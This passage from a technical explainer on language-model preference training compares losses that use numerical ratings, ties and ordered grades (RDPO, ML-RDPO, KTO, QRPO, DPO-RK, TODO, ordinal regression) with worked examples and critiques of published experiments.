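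As with other score-based margins, the difference in quality counts twice, but here that follows from the objective. If the ratings equal the true reward, the exponent becomes r × (1/β + 1/β₁), so the policy is optimal for the true reward with a KL coefficient of ββ₁/(β + β₁). When β and β₁ are both 0.1, this coefficient is 0.05, so RDPO has a weaker KL penalty than DPO at β = 0.1. DPO at β = 0.05 would therefore be a useful control.

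Viano and colleagues also derive a squared version, RIPO:

loss = ( s − (β/β₁) × d − ½ )²

This is Distilled DPO with the target moved up by ½.

### Measuring one reward twice

The second method, ML-RDPO, treats the winner and the rating gap as two measurements of the same reward. It assumes that the winner follows the Bradley-Terry model and that the rating gap equals the true gap plus Gaussian noise with variance V. It also assumes that the two are independent given the prompt and the responses, so knowing the error in the rating gap doesn't help predict which response won.

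Under these assumptions, the likelihood of a label is the probability of the win multiplied by the Gaussian density of the rating gap. The negative logarithm of the product, without its constant, is

loss = −log σ(s) + (d − s)² / (2V)

The first term of the ML-RDPO loss is the DPO loss, and the second is the Distilled DPO loss, with a weight that grows as the noise in the ratings shrinks. With unlimited labels and unbiased ratings, both terms are lowest at the true gap, so adding them doesn't count quality twice.

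For a single label, the minimum is at s = d + V × σ(−s). The rating makes this target finite, which the win alone would not do. In the running example, where the rating gap is 3, the target is 4.3 if V is 100, 3.05 if V is 1, and barely above 3 if V is 0.01.

Because the loss is a sum, the developer can leave out the second term for any pair with no rating. But RDPO puts the rating gap inside the logistic function, so it needs the gap for every pair. If some pairs have no rating, the developer first has to estimate their gaps by fitting a model to the available ratings.

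### Why large gaps are hard to learn from wins

Viano and colleagues prove bounds on how far each method's policy falls short of the best one. They assume that the network can represent the best policy for every reward between 0 and some maximum R, and that the developer restricts training to policies whose fitted reward gaps stay within that range.

For DPO, the bound on the squared shortfall is proportional to

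C × R² × exp(4R) / N

where N is the number of pairs and C is the worst coverage coefficient of any policy the network can represent. The exponential comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. Telling a reward gap of 0 from a gap of 1 is easy, since the worse response wins half the time in one case and about a quarter of the time in the other. With gaps of 5 and 6, it wins once in 149 comparisons and once in 404. With gaps of 10 and 11, it wins once in about 22,000 and once in about 60,000. Each extra unit of reward makes these upsets about 2.7 times rarer, and it takes correspondingly more comparisons to see the difference.

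A rating with Gaussian noise measures a gap of 10 as precisely as a gap of 1. In the bound for ML-RDPO, R² + V can therefore replace the exponential term whenever R² + V is smaller. Real rating scales weaken this advantage because they have a maximum. A response already rated 5 out of 5 can't score higher however much better it gets, so ratings also lose information about the largest gaps.

The bound for RDPO replaces DPO's error with the smaller of that error and the mean squared error of the rating gaps. Accurate ratings therefore help, and bad ones do no harm, if the developer sets β₁ to β times the ratio of the rating error to DPO's error, but in practice nobody knows either error. As the dataset grows, DPO's error shrinks and the ratings should count for less. The bound also measures the policy's shortfall at RDPO's own smaller KL coefficient, so it doesn't compare the two methods on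 quite the same objective.

These are all upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't prove that DPO needs exponentially more data. Viano and colleagues cite a conjecture that no method can avoid the exponential using only a fixed set of comparisons. Ratings also don't solve the problem of responses missing from the dataset, because C appears in every bound. Adding a second penalty, as χPO does, replaces C with the coefficient of the best policy alone, but the researchers found that this could make training numerically unstable.

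### How the combined losses perform

Viano and colleagues trained three supervised fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, based on Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr, on UltraFeedback with its GPT-4 scores. They compared their methods with

- three that use only the winner: DPO, IPO and SimPO;
- Distilled DPO, which uses only the rating gap;
- two that use both: the reward-aware loss from Nemotron-4 340B, and MAPPO, which multiplies the rejected response's β by the rating gap.

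Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each model's responses with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and on ArenaHard, a set of harder prompts. RDPO had the highest win rate on ArenaHard for all three models. On AlpacaEval, ML-RDPO was best for Mistral and Zephyr, the reward-aware loss was best for Llama, and RDPO came second or third for each model.

The choice of β₁ matters a great deal. The table shows AlpacaEval results for Zephyr at β = 0.1. (The published caption describes them as win rates against the untrained model, but that model appears in the same table with 15.1%, so the opponent was probably GPT-4.)

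| β₁ | Margin for a rating gap of 3 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 11.7% |
| 1/10 | 3 | 23.4% |
| 1/40 | 12 | 17.8% |
| 1/100 | 30 | 16.0% |
| 1/125 | 37.5 | 15.2% |

The first row is close to standard DPO, and it did worse than no preference training. The default settings, including a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, probably didn't suit DPO on this model, so DPO is a weak baseline here. Viano and colleagues tried five values of their extra coefficients on Zephyr, chose the best using AlpacaEval, and reused them for Llama and Mistral. This makes the AlpacaEval result somewhat optimistic for Zephyr, but not for the other two models.

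At the chosen β₁ of 1/10, RDPO's margin equals the rating gap. Its loss is then the score-margin loss that Chittepu and colleagues tested on the same dataset, apart from any difference in how the scores were scaled. They found no consistent gain over DPO on AlpacaEval, so RDPO's larger gains may partly reflect the weaker baseline.

The winner labels can't explain much of ML-RDPO's advantage at its best setting, where V is 1/100. In the running example, the rating term then has a gradient weight of 250, compared with 0.378 for the winner term, and the rating term is stronger whenever s is more than 0.01 from its target. This makes ML-RDPO practically Distilled DPO with a larger multiplier. Its learning rate, ten times higher than Distilled DPO's, is a likelier cause of the advantage. With V at 1, ML-RDPO's win rate fell to 2.4%, far below the untrained model's, which nothing in the theory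 predicts.

To test RDPO with bad ratings, the team swapped the two scores in 10% or 30% of Llama's training pairs. Performance dropped quickly with β₁ at 1/40 but hardly changed at 1/10. The form of the loss partly explains this. Swapping the scores in the running example changes the margin from 3 to −3 and the gradient weight from 0.924 to 0.029, so the pair barely contributes to the gradient. Distilled DPO would instead have a target of −3 and train the policy to favour the rejected response. Adding random noise to the scores gave a similar result, and performance dropped less with the larger β₁ when the noise was strong.

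In another experiment, only half of the pairs had ratings. ML-RDPO still did better than DPO on Mistral.

The researchers repeated the main comparison with three SmolLM2 models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. RDPO won more than 90% of comparisons with each untrained model, but the reward-aware loss and RIPO beat it on the smallest model. The best β₁ for the largest model was 0.005, a twentieth of the value used for the 7B models, so a developer can't assume that one setting will work for another model size.

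In these experiments, GPT-4 supplied the ratings and wrote the baseline responses, and Claude judged responses against that baseline, so there were no human judgements. If both models rate, say, long and thorough answers highly, a loss that follows GPT-4's scores more closely will score better in Claude's evaluation whether or not people would agree.

UltraFeedback is also unsuitable for testing the combination of two sources of information, because it has only one. Apart from ties, the winner of each pair is the response with the higher GPT-4 score, so the rating gap fully determines the winner. This contradicts ML-RDPO's assumption of independence. HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators both scored and compared the responses, would be a better test.

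### Good or bad, without a pair

Viano and colleagues acknowledge that RDPO and ML-RDPO use only the rating gap, not the ratings themselves. These methods therefore can't distinguish two excellent replies from two terrible ones with the same gap. A loss on single responses can make this distinction, and it also suits services that collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. However, such a loss is harder to use because the prompt term β log Z(x) no longer cancels.

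Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), from 2024, learns from single responses labelled good or bad. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes KTO as based on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. People judge an outcome against a reference point, and KTO similarly compares a response's log-ratio with a reference point.

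Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, give the loss. Let u be the log-ratio of the response, log(π/π_ref), and let z be an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Then

loss for a good response = λ_good × [ 1 − σ( β(u − z) ) ]

loss for a bad response = λ_bad × [ 1 − σ( β(z − u) ) ]

Training raises good responses above the reference point z and pushes bad ones below it. The two λ coefficients let a developer give more weight to one kind of label, for example if bad responses are rare.

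In the running example, the log-ratios are 2 and −3. If z and both λs are 1, the preferred response, labelled good, has a loss of 0.475, and the rejected one, labelled bad, has a loss of 0.401. Neither loss depends on the other response.

Unlike DPO's loss, KTO's flattens out in both directions. A response labelled good with a log-ratio of −50 has β(u − z) = −5.1, where the curve is almost flat, so it has little effect on training. This protects the policy from mislabelled responses, but it also means the policy learns little from correctly labelled ones to which it assigns very low probability.

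KTO drops the prompt term and maximises a utility instead of the RLHF objective, as Matrenok and colleagues observe. They cite earlier experiments in which KTO did worse than DPO and SimPO. KTO also requires every rating to be converted to good or bad. If the cutoff falls between 3 and 4, a 4 and a 5 get the same label.

Nechnech and colleagues show that such a cut can lose information in programming, where a whole program counts as bad if it fails one unusual test. They split programs into functions, test each function separately, and apply the KTO loss to each function as well as to the whole program. On the two hardest benchmarks, this raised the scores of two small Qwen models by about 8% to 12% relative to ordinary KTO. The absolute gains are small, since the smaller model initially solved only about 5% of these problems. When a language model was used instead of tests to judge the functions,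 it marked too many as failures, and the trained models got worse.

### Numerical scores for single responses

Matrenok and colleagues' method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), uses numerical scores and keeps the RLHF objective. Replacing each score with its quantile q among the reference policy's responses gives the prompt term a known value. The implicit reward of a single response then has a fixed target:

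loss = ( q − β log Z − β log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) )²

At β = 0.1, β log Z is about 0.77, so the policy should make a response more likely only if it scores above 77% of the reference policy's responses to that prompt. The table shows the targets.

| Quantile q | Target implicit reward | Probability relative to the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.32 | About 1/25 |
| 0.77 | 0 | Unchanged |
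| 0.91 | 0.14 | About 4 times |
| 1 | 0.23 | 10 times |

The rows for 0.45 and 0.91 correspond to the average quantiles of rejected and preferred responses, respectively, in one of the team's datasets. Training raises the probability of two responses if both score in the top fifth, and lowers it if both are poor.

Quantiles also remove the problem of scale. They depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or stretching one part of the scale doesn't change them. But every prompt then has the same range from 0 to 1, so a prompt where the responses differ trivially counts as much as one where some are dangerous. Whitfill and Slocum's developer, who cares most about the medical error, couldn't express that priority through quantiles.

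To estimate q, the developer samples responses from the reference policy before training, scores them, and counts how many score no higher than the training response. The team used between 1 and 20 samples per prompt. With one sample, the estimate can only be 0 or 1, so the score is the result of a single comparison. These estimates are rough, but over many prompts they still move training in the right direction on average.

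Matrenok and colleagues ran an unusually thorough comparison with other methods, training 225 models with each method and tuning them all equally. ArmoRM supplied both the scores and the winners. One of the baselines, REBEL, uses the same squared loss on score gaps as Distilled DPO. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, except in the last row, which gives the share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

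| Training data and model | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Air, Llama 8B | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Magpie-Air, Mistral 7B | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| LeetCode, Llama 8B | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

REBEL differs from DPO mainly in using the size of the score gap, so comparing them is the cleanest available test of rating gaps against plain wins. REBEL was never clearly better than DPO, and it was well behind in the last two rows. QRPO beat DPO in four rows and tied in one. On Magpie-Air, QRPO used only one reference sample per prompt, so its advantage there can't come from finely graded scores. On UltraFeedback it used three, so finely graded scores can't explain much of its advantage there either. A better explanation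 seems to be that QRPO gives each response its own fixed target.

Training on winners often makes models prefer long responses, and numerical scores may reduce this bias. ArmoRM's creators trained it to resist the bias. For the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, implicit rewards rose with length under DPO and SimPO but not under QRPO and REBEL. On UltraFeedback, however, QRPO's Llama model won 65.6% of comparisons before the length correction and 49.8% after it, so that model probably wrote much longer responses.

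### Whether the reward model has come back

With DPO, developers no longer had to train a separate network to score responses or repeatedly sample new responses to score. Most methods that use ratings need a separate scorer again. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that their approach reintroduces reward modelling. UltraFeedback uses GPT-4 as the scorer, which developers prompt rather than train. Human ratings avoid a second network only if they cover every response the loss needs. QRPO must also score samples from the reference policy, which in practice requires a reward model or an automatic test.

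The second saving remains because a developer can score the whole dataset once, in parallel, before training starts, and scoring a response is much faster than generating one. The scorer can be larger or smaller than the policy. After scoring, training proceeds almost exactly as in DPO.

Fisch and colleagues argue for using an explicit scorer because it keeps the rewards finite and can score pairs that nobody has judged. If those pairs are varied enough, the squared loss has the same solution as RLHF.

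The policy also learns the scorer's mistakes. To limit this, Fisch and colleagues train against a family of plausible reward models and maximise the policy's improvement under the least favourable one. Their method performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data.

Once a developer has a scorer, the reason to use a fixed dataset is to save computation. At β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues got better results from training on responses sampled from the reference policy than on a dataset written by a stronger model. They haven't compared QRPO with online methods such as GRPO, which could use the same scorer on fresh responses throughout training.

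## Grades as ordered categories

Margins, weights and soft labels all require someone to choose a number for each grade. Statisticians usually handle ordered labels by treating each grade as a possible outcome of the comparison and modeling how likely each outcome is at a given reward gap. A developer can then estimate the thresholds between grades from the labels. The simplest such model adds a tie to the two outcomes of the Bradley-Terry model.

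### Ties as a third outcome

In 1967, Rao and Kupper proposed a model for judges who can't perceive very small differences. The judge perceives the reward gap plus a random logistic error, as in Bradley-Terry, but declares a tie if the perceived gap lies between −α and α. This gives

P(win) = σ(s − α)

P(loss) = σ(−s − α)

P(tie) = σ(s + α) − σ(s − α)

The three probabilities add up to 1, and setting α to 0 gives Bradley-Terry.

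Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a rule that the Rao-Kupper model breaks: the ratio of wins to losses should equal the ratio of the two items' strengths, which is exp(s). It also makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the other two probabilities:

P(win) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−s) + 2ν exp(−s/2) )

P(tie) = 2ν exp(−s/2) × P(win)

A larger ν makes ties more common. When ν = 1, the probability of a win simplifies to σ(s/2)², as if two judges voted independently, each choosing the better response with probability σ(s/2), and a split vote counted as a tie.

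Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) put both models into DPO in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, and call the two versions DPO-RK and DPO-D. They use the implicit reward gap for s and minimise the negative log-probability of the recorded outcome. They assume that equally good responses tie half the time, which makes α equal to log 3, or about 1.1, and ν equal to 1. The table shows the results of both for the running example, where s = 0.5.

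| Recorded outcome | Probability, DPO-RK | Loss | Gradient weight | Probability, DPO-D | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.355 | 1.037 | 0.645 | 0.316 | 1.152 | 0.438 |
| Tie | 0.477 | 0.740 | −0.187 | 0.492 | 0.709 | −0.062 |

A tie has a negative weight because training on it narrows the gap. For a win, the DPO-RK loss is −log σ(s − α), which is ODPO's loss with the same offset for every pair.

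Whether a developer can safely discard ties depends on which model holds. Under Davidson's model, the share of wins among the decided comparisons is still σ(s), so standard DPO would recover the right gap from them. Under the Rao-Kupper model, discarding ties exaggerates the gap. In the running example, the probabilities of a win and a loss are 0.355 and 0.168, and standard DPO would fit a gap of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

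### Training on tied pairs

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of keeping ties in the training data. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of how well a translation matches a reference. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a model with DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap for each post as a tie. Plain DPO requires a preferred response in every pair, so when they trained with it on tied pairs, they marked the marginally better response as preferred.

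The table shows each method's best translation score over a range of β, and its summaries' win rate against human-written ones at β = 0.3, as judged by a reward model. It leaves out a DPO run that scored 67.7 by producing translations three times as long as the references.

| Loss and training pairs | Chinese to English, best BLEURT | Lowest KL at that score | Summaries, win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
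| DPO, clear pairs | 67.1 | 29.0 | 63.7% | 10.0 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 | 58.6% | 4.5 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 | 68.8% | 22.5 |

Adding tied pairs to the training data made plain DPO perform worse but kept its policy closer to the reference policy. If each response in a tied pair would win half the time, the best gap between their implicit rewards is 0, so the policy should keep the reference policy's ratio between the two probabilities. In translation, DPO-RK and DPO-D, two variants that model ties explicitly, stayed just as close to the reference policy without losing quality.

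Training on ties also helped the models recognize small differences. On new tied pairs, the implicit reward gaps from plain DPO trained on clear pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2 at β = 0.1, so the model strongly preferred one of two nearly equal translations. With DPO-RK, the standard deviation was 1.3. When Chen and colleagues used the gaps to classify new pairs as clear or tied, DPO-RK classified 73.1% correctly, compared with 60.1% for the plain DPO model.

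Swapping the preferred and rejected summaries in every tied pair didn't hurt plain DPO, whose win rate rose from 58.6% to 60.9%. The winner labels on those pairs therefore contained almost no information.

These results support modelling ties, but less strongly than they appear to in the table. Chen and colleagues trained DPO-RK and DPO-D only on the mixed data, so part of their advantage over DPO may come from the changed loss on clear pairs rather than from the ties. None of the ties came from human judgements. With 256 test summaries, each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 points. When each method used its best β, DPO on clear pairs and DPO-D both reached 71.5%, at a similar KL. On French-to-English translation, the best BLEURT scores of all four set-ups were within 0.2 points of each other, and plain DPO scored slightly higher on COMET, another automatic measure.

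Guo and colleagues use the Rao-Kupper model in their method, Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization (TODO). They set α to 0.5 and report that results change little for values between 0.1 and 0.8. With α at 0.5, the probabilities in the running example are 0.5 for a win, 0.231 for a tie and 0.269 for a loss.

Two models were trained on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with pairs that had equal GPT-4 scores counted as ties. The total stayed the same, so each tie replaced a pair with a clear preference. The table shows the models' MT-Bench scores.

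| Share of ties | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, TODO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO usually beat DPO, but on Mistral both got steadily worse as the share of ties grew. TODO's best Mistral score came from data without ties, where it is the same as DPO with a margin of 0.5, so its advantage there can't come from learning about ties.

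In another comparison on Mistral, DPO scored higher than TODO without ties, 5.94 to 5.85, reversing the earlier order. Differences of a few tenths on this test therefore mean little. With 20% ties, TODO scored higher, 5.96 to 5.55.

The same comparison included Chatbot Arena data, where people declared the ties themselves. When 17% of the training pairs were ties, TODO's accuracy on test pairs rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. This is the most relevant result for human labels, though the changes are small. On UltraFeedback without ties, SimPO was the most accurate method, at 77.8%.

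### Cutting the reward gap into grades

The ordered logit model extends the same idea to any number of grades. The annotator again perceives the reward gap plus a logistic error, and reports the grade whose range contains the result. Thresholds mark where one grade's range ends and the next begins. If a grade covers perceived gaps from a to b, its probability is the chance of exceeding a minus the chance of exceeding b. The loss is therefore

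loss = −log [ σ(s − a) − σ(s − b) ]

With a single threshold at 0, the only outcomes are a win and a loss, and the training objective is the DPO loss. Thresholds at −α and α add a tie between the two outcomes, and the objective becomes the Rao-Kupper loss.

To find the gradient, write A for σ(s − a) and B for σ(s − b). The derivative of A − B with respect to s is A(1 − A) − B(1 − B), which factorises into (A − B)(1 − A − B). Dividing by A − B and changing the sign gives the derivative of the loss:

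σ(s − a) + σ(s − b) − 1

The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap between the two responses is zero when the gap is halfway between a and b, the limits of the grade's range. Training on a pair marked "slightly better" therefore widens the gap if it is below that midpoint and narrows it if it is above.

The highest grade has no upper threshold, so b is infinite and σ(s − b) is 0. The loss becomes −log σ(s − a), which is a margin loss with margin a. This loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the highest grade has no finite target.

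The table applies the model to the running example, with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and their mirror images below zero.

| Grade | Range of perceived gaps | Probability at s = 0.5 | Loss | Gradient weight | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.231 | 1.465 | −0.231 | 0 |
| Slightly better (k = 1) | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.231 | 1.465 | 0.231 | 1 |
| Better (k = 2) | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.150 | 1.899 | 0.612 | 2 |
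| Significantly better (k = 3) | Above 2.5 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 | infinite |

The three grades that favour the other response share the remaining 0.269. For "slightly better", the derivative is σ(0) + σ(−1) − 1 = −0.231, and for "significantly better" it is σ(−2) − 1 = −0.881. The gradient weight has the opposite sign because training moves against the gradient.

The ordered logit loss reduces an overly large gap much more strongly than a soft label does. At s = 5, a pair marked "slightly better" has a gradient weight of −0.960 under the ordered logit loss and −0.343 under the soft label with p = 0.65.

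The probabilities of all the grades add up to 1 at every gap, so this is a complete model of what an annotator might record. If annotators follow the model and the thresholds are right, the fitted gap for a pair approaches its true gap as the pair receives more labels. A fixed margin would make the fitted gap too large. Khorasani and colleagues likewise describe their own margin losses as "not normalized ordinal likelihoods". They add that an exact model would also have to account for ties and for how the dataset's creators selected the pairs.

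The distance between thresholds also reflects how consistently annotators use the grades. If "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, the model gives it a probability of at most 0.245, reached when the gap is 1. That is too low for two replies that differ only in a spelling error, if every annotator would call the correct one slightly better. With a range from 5 to 15, the highest probability would be 0.987. But the same thresholds apply to every pair in the dataset, including pairs on which annotators disagree, so the model can't fit both kinds accurately.

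### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues use ordinal regression, the statistical name for this kind of model, to train reward models on the HelpSteer grades. Grades from −3 to +3 require six thresholds, which the network learns along with the rewards, so nobody has to decide in advance how much better "significantly better" is. The method stores the distance from one threshold to the next as the exponential of a free parameter. An exponential is always positive, so the thresholds stay in order.

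One of their two losses is the ordered logit loss. The other, the *all-threshold loss*, adds up a separate logistic penalty for each threshold:

- −log σ(s − ζ) for every threshold ζ below the recorded grade's range
- −log σ(ζ − s) for every threshold ζ above it

In the running example, a label of "better" has five thresholds below its range and one above it. The penalties for the thresholds from −2.5 to 2.5 are 0.05, 0.13, 0.31, 0.69, 1.31 and 0.13, which add up to a loss of 2.62. The gradient weights for the three grades are 0.55, 1.55 and 2.55. Successive weights differ by exactly 1 because each higher grade has one more threshold below it. A gap far outside the recorded range is on the wrong side of several thresholds, so the gradient weight can be much larger than under the ordered logit loss, where it never exceeds 1.

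With these thresholds, the all-threshold loss has targets of about 1.1 for "slightly better" and 2.4 for "better", which aren't the midpoints. The loss also isn't the negative logarithm of a probability.

For positive grades, the published formula for this loss doesn't match the ranges in the ordered logit formula. It counts the threshold at the bottom of a positive grade's range as being above that range, so "slightly better" would get the same loss as a tie, and no grade would cover the largest gaps. The description above uses the ordered logit ranges. If the code followed the published formula, the all-threshold loss was at a disadvantage in the experiments.

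### Rewards and thresholds that grow together

When the thresholds are learned, training can make a correctly predicted grade more probable by scaling up the reward gaps and thresholds together. Suppose a pair marked "better" has a reward gap of 2, and the thresholds for that grade are 1.5 and 2.5. The probability of the recorded grade is 0.245. Doubling the gap and both thresholds raises it to 0.462, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.987, although the model's ordering of the responses and its predicted grades haven't changed.

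Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this holds for both losses. If the gap of every training pair lies in the right range, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the multiplier grows. The penalty for a pair in the wrong range grows with the multiplier, so conflicting labels can stop the rewards and thresholds from growing. In a HelpSteer3 run on Llama 3.1 8B, though, the thresholds kept growing throughout training.

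Their remedy is to add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. The best values of λ were between 0.1 and 5. With λ = 1, the thresholds settled quickly. With λ = 0.1, they stayed level for long periods and then jumped, and the rewards were unreliable during the jumps. The researchers excluded checkpoints saved during the jumps when choosing which model to evaluate.

Afsharrad and colleagues say that the penalty guarantees a finite solution, but the highest grade is an exception. Even if every threshold stays fixed, the loss for a pair marked "significantly better" keeps falling as its reward gap grows. A flexible enough network could keep increasing that gap without changing the others. The rewards did settle in the penalised runs, so the limits of the network or the training schedule may have stopped the gap from growing.

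### Symmetric thresholds

The model can learn all six thresholds separately, or learn only the three positive ones and use their negatives as the other three. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if reversing the reward gap also reverses the probabilities of the grades.

Symmetric thresholds are a natural default, and they leave fewer parameters to estimate. Real annotators may be more willing to condemn a response strongly than to praise one, but this would not break the symmetry, because an annotator who marks response 2 as much better than response 1 has also marked response 1 as much worse than response 2. A general reluctance to use strong grades would likewise affect both ends of the scale equally. The thresholds would differ only if annotators treated the two positions differently, perhaps by favouring the response they read first.

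### How well the reward models rank responses

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and compared their losses with simpler ones that use a margin, a weight or a soft label. They tested the reward models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle differences in content and on style. The table compares the symmetric ordered logit loss with the best simpler loss in each setting.

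| Training data and model | RM-Bench, ordered logit | RM-Bench, best simpler loss | RewardBench, ordered logit | RewardBench, best simpler loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.1% | 65.7% (margin) | 84.3% | 80.2% (margin) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 64.7% | 63.0% (weight) | 77.9% | 80.0% (weight) |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 63.7% | 62.7% (soft label) | 76.8% | 80.7% (soft label) |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 67.6% | 67.3% (weight) | 80.7% | 80.5% (soft label) |
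| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 60.1% | 62.0% (margin) | 74.9% | 75.6% (weight) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 61.5% | 60.9% (margin) | 76.4% | 73.0% (weight) |

The ordered logit loss beat every simpler loss in seven of the twelve comparisons. Averaged over all twelve, it scored 71.1%, against 69.4% for the weight, 69.1% for the margin and 66.8% for the soft label. A developer who had to pick one loss in advance would do best with it, but choosing the best of the three simpler losses in each setting would give an average only 0.2 points lower.

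The other ordinal versions did worse. The all-threshold loss averaged 68.0% and the ordered logit loss with six separate thresholds averaged 67.6%, both below the margin and weight methods. Learning the thresholds is therefore not enough by itself to improve on hand-chosen values.

Each result comes from a single random seed. In an experiment with corrupted labels, the researchers moved a share of the HelpSteer2 grades one step up or down at random and retrained the Llama model. Its average RewardBench score was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.8% with 75% of them moved, and 84.6% with all of them moved. Corrupting more labels shouldn't improve the score, so differences of three or four points may be noise.

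Afsharrad and colleagues attribute this robustness to thresholds that absorb systematic errors. However, moving grades up and down with equal probability adds no systematic error. A one-step move also never reverses a winner, since a 1 becomes a 0 or a 2. In this experiment, the exact grade seems to matter little for ranking responses, which weakens the case for modelling it carefully if the developer only needs a ranking. Replacing grades with completely random ones did more harm. The RewardBench average fell to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced and 75.7% with half.

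### How well they predict strength

A reward model with thresholds can also predict the grade itself. Afsharrad and colleagues emphasise that about 85% of its predictions on HelpSteer3 validation data were within one level of the recorded grade, and about 55% were exactly right. On the 448 test pairs of HelpSteer2, 72.5% were within one level and 29.7% were exactly right, compared with 60.2% exactly right on its training pairs. The two datasets use the grades differently, so overfitting doesn't explain all of the difference between them, but the HelpSteer2 test figures are the better guide to how the method does on new pairs from that dataset.

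The sizes of the training and test sets suggest that the researchers kept the pairs with a grade of 0, which make up about 22% of the original data. If so, a model that always predicted a tie would predict the exact grade about 22% of the time.

The researchers also tried training an ordinary reward model first and fitting thresholds to its reward gaps afterwards. The best exact accuracy was 16.1%, with a margin loss, and the best accuracy within one level was 48.7%. They conclude that a model has to learn the rewards and thresholds together.

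The comparison isn't quite fair to the simpler losses, because the researchers fitted thresholds to the frozen rewards but no multiplier. The ordered logit model assumes that errors have a fixed size, so rewards on the wrong scale can't fit it well. The version trained with soft labels predicted the exact grade for only 14.7% of its own training pairs, fewer than it would have by always predicting a tie. Fitting a multiplier as well would be an easy improvement and would show whether joint training is necessary.

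### Smaller errors or smaller rewards

On RewardBench, a Llama reward model trained with the standard Bradley-Terry loss ranked 433 pairs wrongly, while the symmetric ordered logit model ranked 282 wrongly. When the standard model was wrong, it scored the worse response an average of 3.83 points above the better one. The ordered logit model's average was 0.50, which is 87% lower. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that their model makes mistakes mainly on ambiguous pairs and with little confidence.

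A change of scale could produce the same fall in average error, since dividing every reward of the standard model by 7.6 would reduce that error by 87% without changing any ranking. The penalty on the thresholds does shrink the ordered logit model's rewards, and the standard loss has nothing comparable. The largest errors fell from about 20 to about 2.5, almost the same factor as the average, as they would if scale were the main difference.

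Afsharrad and colleagues don't report the size of the gaps on correctly ranked pairs. If those gaps also shrank by a factor of seven or eight, the rewards shrank overall, not just on the model's mistakes. This matters when a developer uses the rewards to train a policy, because dividing all rewards by 7.6 has the same effect as multiplying β by 7.6. A developer who lowered β to compensate would restore the large errors too. The number of errors also fell, and a change of scale can't explain that, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which response scores higher.

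### Ordinal DPO

Afsharrad and colleagues also write out DPO versions of both losses, replacing the reward model's gap with the implicit reward gap. One training step works as follows.

1. Compute s from the log-probabilities of the two responses, as in standard DPO.
2. Look up the thresholds around the recorded grade and compute either the ordered logit loss or the all-threshold loss.
3. Add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds.
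4. Update the policy and the thresholds together.

In the running example, a label of "slightly better" gives a gradient weight of 0.231 on s, so the gradient step raises the preferred response's log-probability relative to the other's. The same step lowers the threshold at 0.5 and raises the one at 1.5, because widening the range between them makes the recorded grade more likely. Pairs with neighbouring grades move the thresholds in the opposite direction.

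Nobody seems to have published a test of these losses. The closest evidence comes from DPO-RK and TODO, which cover the three-outcome case with thresholds chosen in advance. Neither tests several grades of preference or learned thresholds.

Afsharrad and colleagues say their theoretical results largely transfer to DPO, but don't prove it. The symmetry result does transfer, since its proof uses only the formula for the grades' probabilities and doesn't depend on how a network produces the gap.

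The scaling result transfers if the policy can take any form. Multiplying every implicit reward gap by c gives a policy proportional to π_ref × (π/π_ref)^c, which always exists. A real language model may be unable to represent this policy exactly, whereas a reward model can multiply all its scores by changing its last layer. The claim that DPO's convergence guarantees carry over when a penalty restrains the thresholds is made without a supporting argument. The main theorem in the DPO paper is about which rewards a policy can represent, not whether training converges.

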